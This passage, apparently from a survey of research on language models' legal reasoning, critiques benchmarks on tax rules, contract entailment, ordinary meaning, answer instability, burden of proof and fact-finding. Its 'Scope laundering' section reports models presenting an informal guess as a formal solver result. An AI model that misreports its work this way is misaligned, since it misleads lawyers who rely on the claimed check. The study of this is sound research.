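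Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it by more than $5,000 or 10%, whichever is larger, costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Abstaining costs $270, the average that Americans spend on filing. The estimated cost per case was $15.78 for GPT-5 with expert-coded rules, $299 for GPT-5 answering directly and $6,432 for o3 answering directly. The o3 result shows that a few very large mistakes can matter more than the number of correct answers. Smaller understatements cost nothing under this formula, so a system that always set the tax $4,000 too low would have an estimated cost of zero.

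Model-written rules can also work if the model can correct them. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a language model extract the concepts and rules from a statute, check them for consistency and write a program to apply them. The system then tests the program on training cases and revises it until it gets all of them right. Ordinary models, which don't reason at length before answering, scored 76.4% on SARA's tax amounts with this system and 18.8% without it. Models built for reasoning scored 87.0% without the system. These scores count any answer within 10% of the correct one, so they aren't comparable with the exact scores above. The improvement in ordinary models suggests that experts need not code every rule, provided that there are enough solved cases to test the rules on.

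### Exceptions to exceptions

SARA's rules contain many exceptions, but few tests concentrate on exceptions to exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, built one with 225 cases. All three work with Aethis, a company that makes the rule engine they compared the models with. In their invented Spacecraft Crew Certification Act, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. In logical form, the requirement is satisfied if

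$\text{ready} \lor (\text{aged 60 or over} \land \lnot\text{orbital}) \lor \text{1,000 hours}$

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. It tended to treat the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age, and so rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. Simpson and colleagues repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. A prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

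By April most of the failures had gone. Claude Opus 4.6, tested under the same model name and with the same prompts, got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 construction-insurance cases in March, but in April it got them all right, along with 16 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases. The team also withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, because the model got all 11 cases right in a rerun.

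Simpson and colleagues argue that this instability is a reason to use a rule engine, because a model's accuracy can change without notice. That is a fair point for anyone who has to certify a system. But their engine runs the same rules that define the right answers, so its perfect score is not evidence of accuracy. The systems scored similarly on their new set of 20 harder cases. The engine and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20 right, and the other three set-ups got 18 or 19.

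The spacecraft results also bear on the dispute about memory. The statute was invented, so the models could not have memorised case law under it, yet GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 cases right. GPT-3 had failed on far simpler invented definitions three years earlier. Strong models of early 2026 could apply rules they had never seen, at least when the statutes were short and their terms clear.

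### Missing and contradictory facts

All these tests give the model complete and consistent facts, which clients often don't. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) altered 91 of SARA's tax cases in two ways. Of the altered versions, 78 lack a necessary number, such as Alice's income, and 108 contain an added sentence that contradicts the story, such as one saying that Alice and Bob file jointly when the story also has them filing separately. The models could return a dollar amount or decline to answer.

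Four of the six models came within 10% of the right amount on 89% to 97% of the original cases. GPT-5.2 did so on only 30%, although Kordjamshidi and colleagues had found it exactly right on 73% of nearly the same cases. The results probably differ because Sadowski and Chudziak allowed the model to return only a single number, whereas the earlier test had it reason first. The 30% is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.2 can apply the tax code.

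When a number was missing, the six models almost never produced the original answer, and most of them usually declined to answer. When the facts contradicted each other, the four accurate models declined in at most 15% of cases and gave the original answer in 63% to 76%, without mentioning a problem. Yet when asked only to check the facts, the same models spotted 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Adding this check before accepting an answer lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most about five points. The models could evidently detect most of the conflicts, but they did not use that ability while calculating. A Prolog program can have the same problem. If its facts include both statements about Alice's tax return, it may use whichever rule succeeds first.

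The models most often missed conflicts about dependants, where one sentence mentioned a child and another said there were no dependants. Many of these are not strict legal contradictions, because a child counts as a dependant only if conditions on age, residence and support are met. Not flagging them may sometimes be the better legal reading.

In the same checks, the models judged on average that a fact was missing in 80% of SARA's original cases. Their explanations mentioned itemised deductions, adjustments to income, age and blindness, which can all change a tax bill but which the stories do not reliably mention. SARA's official answers depend on assuming that whatever a story leaves out did not happen, much as the Prolog program treats Alice as never separated unless someone has entered a decree.

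## Ambiguous wording and unstated assumptions

Courts rarely get rules as clearly worded as SARA's, or stories with an agreed way to fill their gaps. Sometimes the wording doesn't settle the outcome, as with "equivalent to an outright taking" in Harker's case, or the text leaves out an assumption that readers make without noticing. Deduction alone can't solve either problem, and most tests of legal reasoning avoid both.

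### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, the critic of Holmes's prediction theory, gave the standard example in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers a car, but does it cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars? In logical form the rule is

$\text{vehicle}(x) \land \text{in-park}(x) \rightarrow \text{forbidden}(x)$

Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in the park, and Harker rides a bicycle through it. A solver can derive that the ride is forbidden only if someone has entered the premise that a bicycle is a vehicle. The rule does not contain that premise, so whoever enters it decides the case, and the remaining deduction is trivial.

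The word "vehicle" has open texture, like "dishonestly" in the Theft Act. Ambiguous wording, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings. A sign reading "No cars or bicycles after 6 p.m." may ban cars all day and bicycles in the evening, or ban both in the evening only. The park authority could remove that doubt by repeating the time, but it could not remove open texture entirely, because cases it did not foresee, such as an electric scooter, will eventually arise.

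A text can be clearly worded and still leave an assumption unstated. If a park bans vehicles, an ambulance is a vehicle on any ordinary reading. The doubt is whether the ban has an unwritten exception for emergencies, and a reader who lets the ambulance in relies on an assumption about what park rules are for. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a similar point against Hart with a working army truck that a town mounts on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a survey of the risks when models resolve ambiguous questions, instead gives the ambulance as a hard case of what counts as a "vehicle".

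### One label for a disputed question

If a rule bans vehicles from a park and a benchmark labels bicycles "forbidden", a model gets the point whether it considered if a bicycle is a vehicle or just associated parks with bans, while a model that answers "only if a bicycle counts as a vehicle" gets nothing. SARA removes ambiguous wording, so it doesn't test how models handle such questions.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test from 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the Court's opinion and a dissent gave opposite answers to the same yes/no question, and kept both answers. When shown only the facts and the question, ten recent models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time on average. An ordinary benchmark would count that as 91% accuracy, but the same answers are 9% accurate when scored against the dissents.

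The 91% probably doesn't reflect legal reasoning alone, because the cases date from 2005 to 2025 and the models may have read the outcomes in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built a similar test from 500 split decisions of the federal appeals courts. They changed the names and had a model summarise both sides' arguments with equal strength. GPT-4o agreed with the court 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. These models were older, which could also explain the lower scores.

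Zheng and colleagues also gave the models an anonymous profile of each judge's legal philosophy, such as how much weight the judge gives to a statute's text or its purpose. Accuracy rose from 9% to 41% on the dissents and fell from 91% to 83% on the Court's opinions. The models could therefore adapt their reading to a judge's approach to some extent. A benchmark that records only the winning answer could not have detected this.

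### Contracts relabelled by strict logic

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, a different group from the one behind *PROSE*, tried to separate what a text strictly implies from what readers add to it. They started from ContractNLI, a public collection based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item in their study pairs a passage $P$ from a contract with a statement $H$. The original labels record whether a reader would take the passage to support the statement, contradict it or do neither. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 items by hand under a stricter definition:

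- $H$ is *entailed* if $P \land \lnot H$ cannot be true;
- $H$ is *contradicted* if $P \land H$ cannot be true;
- in all other cases the item is *neutral*.

In one item, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose not stated in the agreement. The item is neutral, though most readers would probably accept the statement, because the passage entails it only with the further premise that the agreement states every purpose of disclosure. If the parties agreed on the phone that the recipient could use the information to price a joint bid that the agreement never mentions, the passage would permit that use and the statement would rule it out.

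The relabelling changed 109 of 400 items (27%), although the published totals for the new labels add up to 500, which would make it 22%. Of the changed items, 71 moved from entailed to neutral, 18 from contradicted to neutral, 14 from neutral to entailed and four from neutral to contradicted. The other two swapped between entailed and contradicted. Many inferences that the original labels accept need a premise the passage doesn't contain.

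People found the strict standard hard to apply. Two annotators gave the same label to 81.0% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether an item was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases.

Some of the strict labels are also debatable. One passage covers all information disclosed, whatever the way or form of disclosure. Wang and colleagues label as neutral the statement that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, because inferring it requires assuming that speech is a way of disclosing information. But that assumption only spells out what "way" means. They label as entailed the statement that it may include *recorded* information, apparently because the passage mentions recording.

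Their guidelines also treat "the company may disclose confidential information" as neutral when the passage permits disclosure to affiliates. That label is correct if the statement means the company may disclose the information to anyone, but if it means disclosure to someone, the statement follows from the passage. The strict definition doesn't determine which reading is right, so the annotator has to interpret the sentence before applying the logic.

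### Accuracy by method

For some of the neutral items, Wang and colleagues added a version with the statement slightly changed so that the passage entails or contradicts it, which brought the collection to 610 items. Always answering "neutral" would be right for 48% of them. Five language models then classified the items in several ways. In the simplest, the model read the annotators' guidelines and answered directly. In the other two shown below, the model first translated the passage and statement into logical formulas. Then either the model or Z3, a symbolic solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, used the formulas to classify the item.

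| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 solves formulas | Unusable Z3 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. That is clearly true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 83.0%, about the rate at which the two annotators agreed. Qwen and Llama gained three or four points, and the other two models lost accuracy. A fourth method gave the models the instructions for formal reasoning but asked only for a label, and it lowered accuracy for all five by 4 to 16 points.

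The labels follow strict logic, so the Z3 solver's low scores don't show that logic is too strict for contracts. Many of its failures were programs that still didn't work after three rounds of repair. On GPT-OSS-120B's remaining items, Z3 was right about 64% of the time, almost the same as when the model reasoned over the formulas itself.

The solver result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to interpret because its published error rate is 25.5%, but its listed misclassifications add up to 12% of the items and none of its programs counts as unusable. If the unexplained 13.5 percentage points were failed programs, Z3 would have been right about 86% of the time when it gave an answer, and the model's lead over the solver would disappear.

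When the models answered directly, they mostly erred by labeling neutral items as entailed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 20.3% of all items when it answered directly, 8.9% when it reasoned over formulas, and 3.9% when the Z3 solver did the reasoning.

### Scope laundering

When a model reasoned over the formulas itself, Wang and colleagues asked it to report what the solver would find, then ran Z3 to check. Models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3 returned "neutral". In the joint-bid example, such a model would report that no counterexample exists, although Z3 finds one immediately. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering* because an informal judgment is presented as a formal result. It affected between 15.3% of cases (GPT-OSS-120B) and 52.5% (Qwen). Without the invalid inputs, Qwen's rate falls to 28.6%.

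These rates measure how often a model's report differs from the solver's result, not how often the model skipped the inference. They therefore count a mistake made while working through the formulas as laundering, but miss a correct guess. A wrong report has the same effect on someone relying on it whether the model made a mistake or skipped the inference, since a lawyer told that a formal check supports a clause would have no reason to check again. Running the solver and showing its output would easily prevent this.

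The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the formulas, which may not match the contract. One passage only required a party to return materials on request, but the model's formulas added permissions and a clause keeping some duties in force after the agreement ended. The instructions had told the models to write down any assumptions from the legal context, so the model was following them, but it assumed too much.

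### When an added assumption is an error

Lawyers also add assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that people normally understand a contractual duty to exclude illegal acts, even if the contract doesn't say so. If a client asked whether she could use a partner's data for something the agreement never mentions, a good lawyer would look for a definition of the purpose before settling on "neutral". Non-disclosure agreements often include one near the beginning. Some of the premises missing from a single passage may be elsewhere in the contract, so some of the 71 relabelled items probably reflect good legal readings that need more than one clause.

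This can't account for all the models' errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, it wrongly labeled more than 100 items as entailed. Even if it followed the original labels on all 71 items that had moved from entailed to neutral, about 50 errors would remain on items that were not entailed under either standard.

A reasonable test is whether the other party could seriously dispute the assumption. Hardly anyone would dispute that speaking is a way of disclosing information, but a party might well dispute that the agreement lists every permitted purpose. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of added premises that would change "neutral" into "entailed" or "contradicted", and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The model could still propose assumptions, but it couldn't add them without the lawyer's knowledge.

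*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested how well readers can supply a missing contract term. Arbel and Hoffman took real signed contracts, hid one negotiated term in each, described a dispute in which that term would matter, and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers got 59% right, and language models given only the rest of the contract got 88% right. The models also did well on 119 recent contracts of other types. When Arbel and Hoffman altered other terms of a deal, the predictions shifted towards the side that the new terms favoured, so the models were responding to the text.

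By one estimate, about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than every group of people. But a party who bargained for an unusual term is the one most likely to need a court to recognise it, and a prediction based on what most parties agree to would tend to favour the other side.

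Arbel and Hoffman infer that many terms the parties never wrote can be recovered too. The experiment can't test this, because the parties had thought of and agreed on every hidden term. In a real gap, they may never have considered the question, or may have left it open because they couldn't agree. Arbel and Hoffman exclude deliberate disagreement from their claim, but a judge can't always tell whether the parties disagreed or never considered the question.

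### Judge Newsom's proposal

American judges often interpret legal texts by their *ordinary meaning*, the meaning a typical English speaker would give them. In the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a landscaper was sued over an injury after he installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard. His insurance covered accidents arising from "landscaping". The appeals court decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom added a separate opinion in which he asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means. He later did the same with "physically restrained", in a case about a robber who pointed a gun at someone without touching them.

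Newsom's main argument is that language models learn from an enormous range of text, from novels to comment threads, so they may be able to predict how "ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases in ordinary life". They can also interpret a whole phrase, whereas a dictionary defines one word at a time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), Newsom still wanted judges to use dictionaries and other traditional tools. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to make a philosophical version of the argument, that models learn words from their public use and so take part in the practice that gives the words meaning.

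Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, reply that judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a legal term means. They dispute that training data reflects natural language use and that companies optimise chatbots to describe ordinary language correctly. They also show, with the two terms from Newsom's cases, that tiny changes to the question can reverse the answer. They were looking for wordings that would do this, so the result shows that a lawyer could manipulate the answer, but not how often it changes by accident. They suggest that judges instead use models as sparring partners, to find arguments about meaning they might have missed. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, also conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

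Another weakness of the training-data argument is that a model asked what "landscaping" means can draw on dictionaries and online discussions of the word as well as its everyday use. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think the model mainly reproduces what people have written *about* words. If so, it would add little to the dictionary, though it might still summarise popular opinion about a word correctly.

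### Rewording the question

Researchers can test whether models' readings are stable and match those of ordinary people, whatever the models learned from. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short insurance disputes like the trampoline case. An earlier study had collected about 30 human judgments on each. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss, wording the question in nine ways. One version offered "yes or no", another "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the person was not covered.

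Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Three models gave the same answer for every dispute when asked the plain yes/no question, so they were not responding to the facts.

Many people would also get the question "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" wrong, and the study did not test the nine wordings on people. A model that always misread this question would never be unanimous across all nine wordings, even if it answered the other eight consistently. On average, GPT-4 gave its more common answer to 7.4 of the nine wordings, which is much better than the count of unanimous answers suggests. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous on only 33% of the items.

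Jonathan Choi, a law professor, ran a broader test of paraphrases in 2025. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had a language model write 2,000 versions of each of five contract questions that Arbel and Hoffman had used, and found that the answers depended heavily on the wording and the choice of model. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the differences in the answers may have been justified.

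Purushothama and colleagues mostly used models with little training beyond text prediction, because they wanted to test Newsom's argument about training data. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about current chatbots. In a follow-up they describe, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still did not match human judgments well.

Among the older models, the closest match to people's judgments came from GPT-4 on the plain yes/no question. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered ($R^2 = 0.60$). With the best cut-off between "yes" and "no", it agreed with the human majority on 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

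The published example of a bad error by GPT-4 is partly due to its instructions. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, probably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 was confident that she was. The researchers had told it to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. The study doesn't describe giving people the same instruction.

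Purushothama and colleagues say that a tool that is wrong one time in six is no use to a judge. Martínez, whose work they discuss, found nearly the same error rate on questions from decided American cases, where GPT-4 agreed with clear majorities of laypeople 83% of the time. He applied a different standard and concluded that models track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. If the aim is to find out what ordinary people think, the model's error rate should be compared with that of judges using dictionaries, who also make mistakes. But a litigant can also ask whether a survey would do better. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful method.

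### The same question twenty times

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models each of their 500 questions from split appeals-court decisions 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

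| Model | Questions with changing answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In a free-speech case about commercial activity, the result depended on whether a restriction was more extensive than necessary, and the same model reached opposite conclusions on this in different runs.

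Greenberg Traurig reports that Newsom defended this kind of variation, arguing that everyday speech varies too and that the variation might even make the models better guides to ordinary meaning. If he is right, answers should vary most where the law or the language is most open to interpretation, so different models should be unstable on much the same questions. But the correlation between any two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability came from the particular model. Only 24 questions produced unstable answers from all three models, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, so the difficulty of the question contributed only a little.

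### What counts as reasonable

Many legal standards don't have a yes or no answer, even in principle. A shop must clean up a spill within a *reasonable* time, but nobody has set the number of minutes. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers in 25 such situations, including how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a building project may overrun. Half the people gave the reasonable amount and half gave the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times with only a number.

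For most questions the models' answers fell within the range of the human ones, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well. But the distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. The models also tended to agree with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them gave landlords 24 hours, and most set the price of a demonstration permit at $50. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard as if it were a rule. On five of the 22 questions with published figures, however, the models' answers were more spread out than the people's.

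Some differences favoured the government and companies:

| Question | People, median | Models, median |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

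Patel and colleagues say that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with answers of 10 and 90 days. They suggest that the models may favour the government and corporations, but say they did not design the questions to detect this.

The models' answers may also reflect actual law. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a removal order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The instructions asked for the *legally* reasonable amount, so a model that reproduced these figures arguably followed the instructions better than the people did. Actual law doesn't explain every difference, though. Police normally need a warrant to attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, but the models' answers allowed tracking without a warrant for twice as long as the people's did.

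The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the average was 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. The largest gap, between graduates and non-graduates, was 0.018. The human groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

An easy way to test the legal-knowledge explanation would be to ask the same questions about an invented country, whose statutes the models could not have read. If the models still answered that 90 days' detention is allowed, they could not be repeating that country's law, although they might be applying the American rule.

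## Finding the facts from the evidence

Suppose a customer slips on a spill in a shop and sues. To judge whether the shop had a reasonable time to clean it up, the court first has to establish how long the spill was there. The customer says an hour, the cashier says a few minutes, and the cleaning log has a gap. The court has to decide whom to believe, and it needs a rule for cases where it can't tell.

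### Burden and standard of proof

Courts must decide even when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory. In such cases they apply the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), each party generally has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. When the evidence about the spill is evenly balanced, the customer loses if she has to prove it was old, and wins if the shop has to prove it was fresh.

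The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. In American civil cases it is usually the "preponderance of the evidence", which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes as a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require a much higher standard.

The standard applies to each element, and this makes the decision more than a single classification. Say the customer must prove that the spill was old and that it caused her fall. The court thinks each is 70% likely, and the two are independent:

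| | The spill caused the fall (70%) | Something else did (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old spill (70%) | 49% | 21% |
| Fresh spill (30%) | 21% | 9% |

If the court checks the elements one at a time, both pass the 50% test and she wins. If it asks whether her whole case is more likely true than not, she loses, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The problem gets worse with more elements. If five independent elements of theft are each 95% certain, the probability that all five are true is only 77%.

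A third approach, relative plausibility theory, compares the two sides' explanations. If the shop's explanation is that the customer slipped on a fresh spill, her account is more than twice as probable as the shop's (49% against 21%), and she wins. In *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, Lazic (2026) argues that this theory is compatible with probability theory, because the first describes the fact-finder's task and the second gives a consistent way to carry it out. On this view, the defence has to offer an alternative explanation, so the shop gets the 21% for its explanation and not the remaining 51%.

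A classifier trained on wins and losses gives one answer for the whole claim, so it can't show which element failed or who had to prove it. Most legal judgment prediction avoids the problem by starting from the court's findings.

### Hearsay

Courts also exclude some evidence. American federal courts generally don't admit hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks published in 2023, has 94 test questions about hearsay, and *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives two of them. In the first, a witness's report that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town is hearsay if it is used to prove that Tom was in town. In the second, Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and this is not hearsay if it is used to prove that Arthur knew English. The model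 has to work out what the statement is supposed to prove, since the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) tested models on 64 of the questions with an explanation of the rule in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 got 57 right, but only 14 of the 19 ordinary hearsay questions. The researchers then added a note that statements about the speaker's state of mind are still hearsay, although an exception may admit them. This raised the model's score on ordinary hearsay to 18, but lowered its score on statements not offered for their truth from 13 to 7 out of 14. A second revision raised that score to 14 and the total to 59. The model clearly used the text of the rule, and it applied the first correction too widely. The final gain of two questions means little, because the researchers wrote the first revision partly in response to Opus's errors on these same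 64 questions.

The task also covers only the definition of hearsay, not the exceptions. *FramingQA* (2026) reuses the task and leaves out the exceptions too, so a court might still admit a statement for which "yes" is the correct answer.

### Predicting the court's findings

Liu and colleagues built the most direct test of the step from evidence to facts. They took 657 Chinese civil judgments, covering ten kinds of dispute such as leases, inheritance and injuries, and extracted the claims, each side's evidence, the court's findings and the result. The courts fully supported 631 of the 1,630 claims, partly supported 621 and rejected 378, so always predicting full support would be correct for 38.7% of claims.

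In one case, a landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan from a restaurant tenant. The landlord submitted evidence that the tenant had still not moved out on 7 July 2023, while the tenant submitted a closure application and a chat record giving 31 May. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and awarded about 36,000 yuan. A model has to settle the date before it can decide whether the tenant owes rent for June.

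Liu and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the result of each claim. The model could go straight from the evidence to the judgment, or first write out the facts it thought the court would find and use them alongside the evidence. In the third version it received the court's actual findings. The table gives the percentage of claims that general-purpose models got right:

| Model or group of cases | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's findings |
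|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Average, both sides submitted evidence | 43.6 | 44.1 | 45.9 |
| Average, defendant submitted none | 51.6 | 54.4 | 57.5 |

They report that predicting the facts first closes 38.5% of the gap between evidence and findings. That gap is only 3.7 percentage points, so the gain is 1.4 points, or about 23 claims per model. Roughly three quarters of the gain comes from cases where the defendant submitted no evidence. When both sides submitted evidence, and there was a conflict to resolve, the average gain was 0.6 points and GPT-4o got worse.

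The small gap doesn't mean that the models were good at finding facts. Even with the court's findings, the best model was right only 56% of the time, partly because a small difference in the amount awarded turns "fully supported" into "partly supported". Errors in this last step can hide errors in the facts. Liu and colleagues also found that judgments tended to be more accurate when the predicted facts were closer in overall meaning to the real ones. But this similarity measure is too crude for the lease case, since "moved out on 31 May" and "moved out on 7 July" would probably count as very similar.

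The models' clearest weakness is in applying the burden of proof. Some claimants lost every claim even though the defendant had submitted no evidence, presumably because their own evidence fell short or the law was against them. Working from predicted facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 19% of these claims and GPT-4o on 30%. When the claimant won every claim and the defendant had submitted no evidence, they were right on 94% and 88%, respectively. The models seem to have treated uncontradicted evidence as proof, though the percentages imply that there were only 57 claims in the group where claimants lost.

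Liu and colleagues also report a bias towards the party whose evidence comes last. When the defendant's evidence moved from first to last, the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the claimant rose from 1.8% to 18.4%. The true rate was 17.2%. The other five models' loss predictions changed by less than one percentage point each. The three strongest models all predicted fewer complete wins for the claimant when the defendant's evidence came last.

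The models read a short description of each piece of evidence, taken from the judgment, and never the contract or recording itself. The description often included what the party wanted the item to prove. Liu and colleagues say that the missing detail makes the task harder. But the descriptions may also make it easier, because a judge who already knew the outcome chose what to mention. The models date from 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

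### Learning from what people said in court

Transcripts avoid that problem because they exist before the judgment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning*, used the claims and transcripts of what the judge, parties and witnesses said in 70,482 Chinese disputes over private loans. They trained a neural network to jointly predict the result of each claim and ten facts from the court's findings, such as whether the parties had agreed on a loan period.

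The network judged 86.5% of the claims correctly when it read the transcripts and 86.6% when it read the judge's summary of the facts instead. Always answering "supported" would have been correct about 75% of the time. But the network was clearly less accurate at identifying the facts from the transcripts, with an average F1 of 85.6%, against 93.0% from the summary.

One possible reason is that lenders win most of these cases, and many disputed facts do not change the result. The judge's questions in the transcript may also show what she considers decisive. Ma and colleagues found that some evidence in the judge's summary never came up in the debate, which would lower the score on facts even for a model that understood the debate perfectly. Liu and colleagues' much lower scores are not comparable, because their models were not trained on the task and the disputes they studied were more varied.

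### Recognising insufficient evidence

Chinese criminal judgments contain almost no examples of failed proof, because courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand. Prosecutors drop weak cases earlier. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, therefore collected 4,630 prosecutors' decisions. A model reads the facts, a list of the evidence and the history of the investigation, and chooses between prosecution and three reasons for not prosecuting. The scores are macro-F1 for the first two columns and F1 for the others:

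| Model | Naming the charge (older court data) | Prosecutor's decision | Insufficient evidence | No criminal liability | Guilty, punishment waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Insufficient evidence was the easiest of the three reasons to recognise. This is the best sign so far that recent models can tell when proof falls short, unlike the small models described earlier that found charges established on a bare accusation. But the models also had the case history, which records whether the prosecutor had sent the case back for more investigation. That is a good sign of weak evidence even to someone who hasn't read any of it.

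Lu and colleagues removed obvious leakage, such as sentences stating that the evidence was sufficient. They also had experts expand facts that were too brief to support the decision. The experts knew the outcome when they made these additions, so they may have reintroduced some leakage.

Training on outcomes alone didn't teach a smaller model the distinction. Lu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for each correct decision, using a training set in which 55% of cases had insufficient evidence. Its recall for that class rose from 0.24 to 0.91, but its precision fell from 0.64 to 0.08 and its F1 from 0.34 to 0.14. The model answered "insufficient evidence" more often, and was usually wrong when it did.

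Strong models can also be overconfident about mixed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a fact-checking study, a panel of language models could decline to take a side, but it took one in 28 cases where the evidence pointed both ways. Its average confidence in those cases was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when it was right to take a side, and 16 of the 28 would have passed a minimum confidence threshold of 0.90. A court has to notice that the evidence is balanced before it can apply the burden of proof, even though it can't answer "mixed".

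### Simulated trials

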